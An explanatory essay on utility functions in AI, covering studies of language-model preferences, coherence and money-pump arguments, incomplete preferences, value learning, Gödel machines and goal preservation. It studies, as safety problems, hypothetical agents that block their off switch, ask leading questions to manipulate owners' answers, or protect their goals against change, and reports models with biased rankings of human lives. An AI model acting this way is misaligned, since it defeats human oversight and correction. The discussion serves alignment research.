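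*Utility Engineering* looked for such preferences in 23 models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

They then fitted a utility function to the answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities with its own mean and variance. For any two outcomes, let $d$ be the first mean minus the second and $s^2$ the sum of the two variances. The model should prefer the first outcome with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, which is the proportion of a standard bell curve below $d/s$. If two outcomes have means of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5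 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

Utility functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, even when the question described an uncertain event and left the model to judge the odds.

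The researchers also tested whether the models' rankings reflected consequences. They made up 20 scenarios in which a starting situation led to a good or bad outcome with known probabilities. For instance, one starting situation might have a 70% chance of leading to the good outcome and another a 20% chance. The larger the model, the more closely its ranking of the starting situations matched their likely outcomes. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, which suggests that it depended on what the models had learned about how the world works.

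Simple statistical tools could also predict an outcome's utility from the activity inside the larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about utility, but not that the information affects what the models do.

Some of the rankings are disturbing. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. They also found that larger models have similar preferences, and they suspect that overlapping training texts are the reason.

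This design can show that a model ranks outcomes coherently. The questions about lotteries and starting points make it unlikely that the ranking is just a list of memorized opinions. But a model gives up nothing by choosing "A", and its choice has no effect on what happens, so the answers don't show whether it would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. The earlier open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, have the same limitation.

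The ranking may also vary with the prompt. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that they complied more often when they could write out their reasoning first. They then had one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, choose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. By default, it usually took whichever option paid more on average, as if its utility were proportional to money. When the prompt asked it to act afraid, it almost never gambled.

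Tak and colleagues describe such shifts with a utility of $x^\rho$ for an amount $x$, where a lower $\rho$ means more aversion to risk. Suppose an agent can have $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. With $\rho = 1$, the gamble has an expected utility of 10 and the certain $5 has a utility of 5, so the agent should gamble. With $\rho = 0.5$, the utilities are 1 and about 2.2, so it should take the $5. The fitted $\rho$ was close to 1 for the unprompted model and lower for the one prompted to be frightened. If a sentence in the prompt can change the function this much, a fitted utility function describes a model in a particular role.

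### Will a model work for what it prefers?

People who want something usually make an effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, much as *Utility Engineering* had done. The functions predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, so these models also had coherent rankings.

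Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt presented the task as a competition and said what a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. In one version, the sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality. In the other, it would fund an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared 8,400 pairs of entries, one from each version, and judged which was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

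For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in ways unrelated to the model's ranking. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first of the two conditions, excluding ties.

| Conditions compared | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
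| Appeal to do well or no appeal | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none mentioned | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Promising a model its preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of its work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. An appeal to do well clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better and the judges could tell when they did.

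Other explanations for the null result also did poorly. The effect was no larger for pairs of outcomes that were further apart in utility, which counts against the explanation that the promised outcomes were too similar. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either. The models also don't seem to have been doing their best for both outcomes already, because their essays for preferred outcomes were no better than those written under the ordinary prompt, and the appeal easily beat that prompt.

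This design can detect a motive, but the experiment didn't show one. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so there may be a small effect, but not one nearly as strong as the appeal's. A model might also have a motive but doubt the sponsor, since nothing in the prompt shows that the money exists. Harmful promises did make the work worse, as the last row of the table shows, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may be a trained response to harmful requests. They also note that they didn't test the most advanced models.

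Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences "are not necessarily a safety concern". That is reasonable if the worry is that a model will secretly work towards the outcomes it ranks highest. But even if the ranking doesn't motivate the model to pursue anything, a biased ranking could do damage when somebody asks the model to divide medical aid between countries, because that is the same kind of choice that produced the ranking. They cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) that is consistent with this. It found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks.

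### Judging what someone else would pay

Some software uses a language model to estimate a customer's preferences, then chooses a flight or hotel based on the estimates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a single utility function could account for such estimates. They told six models what a user cared about and asked for dollar amounts in two ways. First, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. Second, they presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change before the user was indifferent between them.

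The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $480 for another, and the airlines charge $300 and $350. The user would gain $100 from the first flight and $130 from the second, so the second could cost $30 more before the user was indifferent between them. If the model's other answer is that the second flight would have to be $20 cheaper for the user to be indifferent, its two answers imply different choices of flight.

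The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times and averaged the answers, so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency. They sorted the questions into nine groups and fitted a utility function to each group, with a separate value for every item. Five of the six models were inconsistent in all nine groups, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, was inconsistent in four. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels, though the hotel questions had a different structure, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

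*Utility Engineering* asked models what they themselves would prefer, while Ford and colleagues asked them what somebody else would pay. A model could have coherent preferences of its own and still be bad at estimating a stranger's. Their test is also stricter because it requires consistent dollar amounts, not just a consistent order. A model might always rank the second flight above the first but give conflicting answers about how much better it is.

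The results therefore aren't evidence for or against the model having a ranking or motive of its own. They do show that a program shouldn't treat these estimates as measurements of one underlying utility function. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people's answers about prices also depend on the wording, so we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

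### Costs inferred from decisions

A utility function can also describe the trade-offs a model makes in its work. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models simplified medical cases and let them diagnose a disease, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model how likely the disease was in each case. They then calculated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral would best explain each model's decisions.

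For example, if a false alarm costs 1, a missed disease 4 and a deferral 0.5, a doctor who minimizes expected cost should rule out the disease when its probability $p$ is below 12.5%, because $4p$ is then less than 0.5. The doctor should diagnose it when $p$ is above 50%, and defer in between. Different costs would give different thresholds, so an observer can infer the costs from the thresholds.

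This only works if the costs are the same for every patient. Yamin, Tang and colleagues point out in an earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), that if utility may depend on everything in the patient's record, a trivial function like Dewey's will fit any set of decisions. They also test whether a model's decisions reflect the probabilities it reports. The decisions contained some information about the patient's condition that the reported probabilities left out, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

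The table shows how many of each model's decisions minimized expected cost, first using the costs the model reported using and then using costs fitted to its decisions. For the last column, the researchers added the true probability of disease to the prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
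| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The models were poor at describing their own trade-offs. Their descriptions usually rated a missed disease as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The decisions of such a model are therefore a more reliable guide to how it weighs errors than its own description.

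The middle column is weaker evidence of consistent trade-offs than it looks, because the models deferred almost every decision in some of the medical settings. If deferring costs 0.01 in the example above, a doctor should defer unless the probability of disease is below 0.25% or above 99%. Such a low cost fits a model that defers by habit just as well as one that has carefully weighed the dangers. The last column is better evidence, because the models made more definite decisions when they had a probability to use.

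The researchers also tried to give the models a utility function by stating the costs in the prompt. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often fell short of the target or overshot it, and sometimes moved the wrong way. Adding the true probability to the prompt should have changed only the models' beliefs, but it changed their implied costs, making them act as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. A developer who measures a model's implied costs with one prompt therefore can't assume that those costs will stay the same after adding a fact to the prompt.

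## Does an agent need a utility function at all?

Most of the language models that estimated a customer's preferences gave dollar amounts that no single utility function fits. Many writers on AI safety expect such inconsistencies to fade as systems become more capable, because an agent whose preferences fit no utility function can end up giving away things it values and getting nothing in return. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this as a reason to think about future AI systems in terms of expected utility.

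### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea, and would pay a cent to swap any drink for one they prefer. They start with a cup of tea and 10 cents.

| Trade | Drink afterwards | Cents left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Tea | 10 |
| Tea for milk | Milk | 9 |
| Milk for coffee | Coffee | 8 |
| Coffee for tea | Tea | 7 |

The drinker preferred the new drink every time, but now has the same tea and 3 cents less. A trader could repeat the offers until the money ran out, so philosophers call this a money pump. The drinker has followed a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy (here, refusing to trade) is better in some way the drinker cares about and worse in none. No utility function on the three drinks can represent preferences that form such a loop.

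This pump supports transitivity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it rules out only loops of preference. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, but has no preference between tea and milk, violates transitivity without having a loop for a trader to exploit.

A different money pump supports the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers vanilla to strawberry, but would rather have a coin toss for strawberry or nothing than a coin toss for vanilla or nothing. It holds a ticket for the vanilla toss and pays a cent to exchange it for a strawberry ticket. If it wins, it pays another cent to exchange the strawberry for vanilla. It could have kept its first ticket and got the same ice cream for free. An agent that plans ahead might foresee this and refuse the first exchange, so the argument needs a more elaborate version for such agents.

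Nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss to an agent that violates continuity. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), which Riley Harris summarizes, Adam Bales considers an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, a 0.1% risk, or any smaller one. Paying may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny.

The remaining axiom, completeness, is the most disputed. A prior question is what we could learn from an agent's consistency even if it satisfied all four axioms.

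### Consistency without a goal

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that an agent can avoid every dominated strategy without pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense, since any behaviour maximizes some trivial utility function. For example, if the tea drinker prefers a history in which they pay to trade drinks until they are back where they started, then paying 3 cents loses them nothing they care about. The money pump shows a loss only if we assume that the drinker cares about which drink and how much money they end up with.

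Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) makes an assumption of this kind explicit by giving value only to the state of the world at some final time. In that setting, an agent that sometimes ends in one final state when it could have reached another, and sometimes does the opposite, can't strictly prefer either state. Consistency then rules something out, because preferences about how the agent reaches a final state no longer count.

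One reply to Shah is that training supplies the missing assumption. Developers who reward a system for results will tend to train away habits that waste money or time, including going in circles. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that coherence also pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. For example, a shopping agent that cares somewhat about its remaining budget has a reason to drop preferences that let traders drain it.

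Both replies give reasons to expect goal-directed systems. But they assume a developer who rewards results or an agent that already cares about results, so they don't show that consistency alone would produce a goal.

### An agent that can't compare

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that writers on AI had cited for the claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to expected utility but don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose probabilities break certain rules will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain its beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences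 are complete and transitive.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's example of a third possibility is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference even then, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

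The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), but has no preference between either of them and the album (B). If we treat a lack of preference as equal utility, no utility function fits, because A and A-minus would both need the same utility as B, and therefore the same utility as each other.

The pump for completeness starts with the agent holding A. Someone offers it B in exchange, and then offers A-minus for B. The agent may accept both offers, since neither gives it something it likes less than what it has. It then has the egg but not the dollar, when it could have kept both. However, the agent could also have refused either offer without going against its preferences, whereas the tea drinker preferred to make every trade.

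Thornley therefore proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent refuses A-minus and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

Thornley proves that this holds for any agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and can predict its own later choices. The rule could trap such an agent only if every later option was worse than one it had turned down, but the agent would have foreseen this and not turned that option down. An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming may still lose its dollar, but Thornley blames this on its ignorance. Ignorance can also lose money for an agent with complete preferences, for example if it sells a share the day before the price doubles.

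The rule requires memory, which seems a small demand on a capable agent. Two agents with the same preferences may both own the album, yet respond differently to an offer of the egg because only one used to own the egg and the dollar. Thornley adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they can't be used against an agent whose preferences have gaps.

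In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) also denies that rationality requires completeness. He defends a weaker condition that allows gaps in an agent's preferences but rules out any loop of preferences that contains a strict one.

### Committees and contracts

An agent with gaps in its preferences may behave like a group. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) imagines a committee of two that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. They will swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but they will never swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse. The committee's preferences don't form a loop, so nobody can money-pump it, even though it has no single utility function.

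Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any loop-free preferences over a finite set of options, though it may need more than two members. He thinks financial markets work this way. Even if each trader maximizes a utility function, the investments they hold together at the same prices may depend on who gained wealth in earlier trades. Traders also won't spontaneously hand their wealth to each other.

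He later changed his mind about whether such a committee avoids dominated strategies. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that its members would gain by signing a contract to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, the two members have these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would like a change from mushroom to pepperoni, but suppose nobody offers one. They start with mushroom a quarter of the time, in which case someone offers them anchovy. Otherwise they start with anchovy, and someone offers them pepperoni. Their expected utilities depend on the contract:

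| Contract | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 0% | 75% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives his up, David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would reject the contract in the middle row because he would lose too much anchovy. The last contract keeps the chance of anchovy at 75% and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, so both of them gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system will keep making such contracts until no such gaps remain, and will then act like a single utility maximizer.

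They offer this as an intuitive argument and list several weaknesses. The argument only works if the members agree about which offers are likely. The members must also care about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. If they considered the future while trading, they might accept a topping they dislike so they could swap it later.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) replies with a formal version of Thornley's approach. Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It discards any plan it likes less than another, then uses the plans it could have chosen earlier to break some of the remaining ties. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. A committee that followed this rule and could randomize would adopt a deal like the one in the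 last row, because both members prefer it to keeping their vetoes. It could do so without settling its preferences in every other situation.

The remaining worry is that the rule might gradually make the agent act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that an agent can choose a plan without acquiring a preference. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. Petersen also proves that in some cases where the agent can't foresee the choices it will face, its preferences never become fully complete.

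A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* objected that this only moves the problem to the first step, when the agent settles on a plan. The two sides agree about what the mule does once it has set off, but disagree about whether an arbitrary choice at the start is enough for someone who wants a machine to remain without a preference.

### Will capable systems avoid exploitation?

Even if the money pumps for every axiom succeeded, we would still need to know whether AI systems will become immune to them. According to an argument Bales sets out, they will, because competition will push developers to work hard on making AI capable, and being exploitable makes a system less capable.

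According to Harris, Bales rejects this claim and two others: that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximizer will do. The pressure to avoid exploitation does seem uneven. A trading program with a loop in its preferences will soon lose money if it meets clever opponents every day, and its owners will fix or replace it. A similar loop in a medical program may do no harm if nobody ever offers the program the relevant series of choices, and removing the loop could take effort better spent on diagnosis.

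For the reason Shah gave, we can't predict whether a machine will cure patients or make paperclips just from learning that it maximizes expected utility. Bales suggests that working out what goals, if any, an AI system is likely to develop may sometimes be more useful than finding the right formal model of its decisions. He still thinks expected utility can be a reasonable simplifying model, as long as its users remember which axioms they have merely assumed.

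### Building an agent without one fixed function

A rule-follower such as payroll software needs no utility function, but its designer has to decide what it should do in every situation it may encounter. Rules can also conflict. A cleaning robot may have one rule against leaving a spill unmarked and another against blocking a fire exit. If a spill is in front of the exit, the designer must have decided in advance which rule takes priority. The designer must also have decided how likely an action has to be to break a rule before the robot treats it as a violation.

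An imitator copies someone else's behaviour, so its designer doesn't have to state the reasons for it. The designer still chooses whom to copy and how to measure how far the copy differs from the original. A car that learns from a human driver may match the driver's steering to within one degree on average, but one degree matters much more beside a cliff than in an empty car park. If the imitation is good, an observer may be able to predict the car by assuming it wants what the driver wanted.

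A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If it accepts any plan with an average score of at least 5, it treats a guaranteed 5 and a guaranteed 10 as equally good. But it accepts a coin toss between 10 and 3, which averages 6.5, and rejects one between 5 and 3, which averages 4. Mixing the same 3 into two equally good options has made one better than the other. This violates independence, so no utility function on the outcomes describes these choices. The designer still has to supply the score and the threshold. The order of the search also matters, because the satisficer will carry out the first plan that passes, even if it involves flooding the kitchen.

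Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, holds that reinforcement tends to produce agents whose values are contextual influences on their decisions, called shards, which grew stronger because they led to reward in certain situations. Seeing a biscuit may activate one shard in a person, and meeting a friend may activate another, but neither shard is a ranking of all possible worlds. Shards resemble Wentworth's committee members, but their strength varies with the situation and they needn't have vetoes. Designers of such an agent choose the situations it trains in and what to reinforce there, rather than writing down its values. To know what values the agent would have, they would need a theory of how those choices shape them.

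### Gaps as a safety feature

Some researchers want an AI system to have incomplete preferences. The robot at the junction was indifferent to being switched off only when two rewards were exactly equal, but a preferential gap can remain when the options change slightly, as the gap between the egg and the album did despite the extra dollar. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, therefore proposes training agents to have such gaps so that they stay useful without resisting shutdown.

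In his version, the agent has preferences between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between courses of different lengths. In 2025 he argued that, under further conditions, such an agent can maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, for example by giving each length a fixed weight.

Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of being switched off at one o'clock, and otherwise works until five. It expects to clean 10 tiles by one or 30 by five. It could instead spend time blocking its off switch, which would cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10% but reduce the tiles it cleans to 8 by one or 28 by five.

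| | Average number of tiles | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 20 | 20 |
| Blocks the switch | 26 | 18 |

A robot that maximizes the average number of clean tiles blocks the switch. The robot with fixed weights leaves it alone, because blocking the switch means fewer clean tiles at every length. But the second robot still uses a utility function to compare plans of the same length. Its designers have to write that function, choose the weights and define what counts as being switched off.

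Designers also have to decide how gaps in an agent's preferences affect its choices between gambles. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. Both boxes have the same chances of containing the egg or the album, so the extra dollar seems a decisive reason to take the right-hand box. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the actual contents of the two boxes, which seems to make either choice acceptable. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent should take the box with the dollar. The agent's preferences about eggs and albums don't determine which box it should take, so its designers need a further rule.

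In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley gives a different reason to avoid a single utility function. Some objectives are independent, and reducing them to a common measure violates strong ethical intuitions. The alternatives Eckersley considers include preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked and probability distributions over several complete rankings.

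### Learning which function to maximize

Dewey proposed a design of the second kind. LessWrong's *Value learning* quotes his suggestion of giving an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a rule that assigns each one a probability based on the agent's history. At step $k$, the agent chooses

$$a_k = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<k}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far, and $h$ runs over the complete histories that might follow. The agent scores each complete history with every utility function in the pool and weights each score by the probability of that function given that complete history.

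*Value learners & wireheading* explains the idea with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone has two utility functions. One gives 1 if its owner gets ham and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for cheese. The drone initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to the ham function and 0.4 to the cheese function, so bringing ham without asking has an expected utility of 0.6.

It could also ask the owner, who gives the right answer 90% of the time. The delay costs 0.05 on either function. If the owner says "cheese", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the cheese function to

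$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86,$$

and the drone brings cheese. If the owner says "ham", the probability of the ham function rises to about 0.93. The drone brings the right sandwich 90% of the time, so asking is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and it asks.

The drone asks only because it judges its plans by the probabilities it will have after hearing the answer. If it used its present probabilities, bringing cheese to an owner who had asked for cheese would score 0.4 and bringing ham would score 0.6. The drone would bring ham whatever the owner said, so it would have no reason to ask. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) warns more generally that an agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones, and may lead it to manipulate the learning process.

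Using the later probabilities can reward manipulation if the rule for updating them is wrong. Suppose the drone can ask, "Ham, as usual?", and its owner says yes 95% of the time regardless of what they want. If the designers' rule treats this yes like an honest answer, the drone expects a score of about 0.88 from the leading question and 0.85 from the honest one, so it asks the leading question. A correct rule would leave the probability of ham at 0.6 after such an answer, and the leading question would be worth only 0.55.

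The designers could have detected the mistake. When the evidence isn't manipulated, the average of the probabilities the drone might end up with must equal the probability it starts with. The faulty rule lets the drone expect its probability for ham to rise from 0.6 to 0.89 just because it asked a certain question. Armstrong reports that the manipulation problem is fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though agents with other designs may be harder to fix.

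The designers must also put the functions in the pool on a common scale. If they doubled the cheese function, it would still describe the same preferences for an owner who wants cheese. But a drone that couldn't ask would then score 0.8 for bringing cheese and 0.6 for bringing ham, so it would switch to cheese without having learned anything about its owner.

A value learner also has a single utility function in one sense. The inner sum in Dewey's formula is a function that gives each complete history a number, and it doesn't change as the drone learns. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a similar model, in which the utility function is an explicit part of the system, whether it comes from data or from a programmer. The drone's designers specify its utility function indirectly, through the pool, the starting probabilities, the scale, and the rule for what counts as evidence, so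 they never have to state whether its owner likes ham or cheese.

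## Does a program that can rewrite its own code still need a utility function?

The sandwich drone can revise its estimate of what its owner wants, but not the formula it uses to score its plans. A program that can rewrite its own code could change the formula too. According to the common short account, somebody must still specify a utility function for such a program.

### Rewriting as an action

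Rewriting its own code is one of the actions a program can take. Suppose a chess engine wins 60% of its games and can either keep its search routine or replace it with one of two others. The first would win 70% of games, while the second would capture more pieces but win only 50%. The current code has to make the choice because the new code isn't running yet, so the choice depends on the standard the current code applies. An engine that rates routines by games won will install the first, and one that rates them by pieces captured will install the second.

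The same reasoning applies when the engine considers replacing its standard. An engine that scores wins might consider counting captured pieces instead, but it would judge the switch by its effect on wins. If it did switch, it would judge the next change by captured pieces. A series of rewrites could end with a program that the original engine would have rejected, unless each version looked far enough ahead.

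A program can rewrite its own code without any standard for judging the changes. For example, it could flip a random bit in its own file every hour, though it will eventually crash. A standard is necessary only if the changes are to count as improvements, and even then it can be outside the program. Somebody could run a thousand copies of the bit-flipping program and keep whichever plays the best chess.

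The standard doesn't have to be a utility function either. An engine could accept new code only if the code is faster and wins at least as often. This rule doesn't specify how much speed is worth one lost game, as a utility function would have to. The short account is therefore too strong. A self-improving program needs some way to tell better from worse, and a utility function is the most complete way to do that.

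Randomness doesn't affect the argument, because expected utility allows for chance, whatever its source. The same is true of quantum hardware, which the newcomer to LessWrong also asked about. Suppose a routine on a quantum computer loses one game in ten because of a hardware error and wins 70% of the rest. It wins 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of its games, so an engine that scores wins would choose it over a routine that wins 60%.

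### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) turned this argument into a design. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its utility. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, whatever the designers know about the environment, the initial software (including the searcher) and the utility function. A typical utility function is

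$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right],$$

where $s$ is the machine's internal state at the present time $t$, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The distribution $\mu$ describes how the environment behaves. In the terms of reinforcement learning this is a value function. The designers can choose something else, such as the worst-case reward. *2006* (2007), a history of AI, describes the machine's goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function".

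The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that program. It runs the program once it has proved that, at some moment $t_1$,

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1).$$

The right-hand side includes everything the machine might do if it stayed unchanged, such as finding a better rewrite tomorrow. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The left-hand side includes all the later rewrites that the new software would make, so a change that leads to disaster three rewrites later would fail the test, provided the axioms describe the world correctly.

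The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new version. If repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine may delete its own proof searcher to save time. It can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one.

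The demand for proof also limits the machine. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never make some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove that any rewrite is useful. A real machine also has limited time and memory for its proofs. On hardware that makes random errors, no theorem is certain, so the machine would have to work with statements that are true with some probability. Schmidhuber suggests that this probabilistic version may be the most realistic, because all physical hardware makes errors.

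### Protecting the goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the reasoning with a machine that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. The machine can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. A future self that makes thumbtacks would produce few paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal.

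Hibbard proved a version of this claim. In his framework, a policy maps the history so far to an action and the policy that the agent will use next. An agent that always picks the pair with the highest expected utility will always keep its current policy. If another policy did strictly better after a certain action, it would have to do better after at least one of the observations that could follow. But the current policy would also return the best available pair after that observation, so the other policy can't do better there.

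The proof has three assumptions:

- The agent discounts the future at a constant rate.
- The environment can't read or alter the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, as a Gödel machine does.

The rate of discounting matters. Suppose a robot divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$. Today it prefers 11 clean tiles in 101 days to 10 clean tiles in 100 days, because 11/102 is more than 10/101. On day 100 it will prefer the 10 tiles, because 10 is more than 11/2. The robot disagrees with its future self, so today it has a reason to rewrite how it will discount later.

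Hibbard's result still allows the agent to learn. In his framework, the agent improves its model of the world by looking back over its history, which doesn't count as changing its policy. The framework leaves out the agent's hardware, which the agent may well want to upgrade.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that Omohundro's argument works for some ways of calculating expected utility and fails for others. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets either the agent's next policy or its next utility function. The agent can make any such change at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but a proof that an agent won't use this power also covers agents with less of it.

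Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at step $t$, which gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and let $\pi_{t+1}$ be the policy it will have after the present action. Let $h'$ be the history once that action has had its effect. The model then allows three ways to value an action:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(h')\right] \\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h') + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi}(h')\right] \\
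\text{Realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h') + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\right]
\end{aligned}$$

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function, but it assumes that it will keep following its present policy $\pi$ even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its future actions from the policy it will have after any self-modification.

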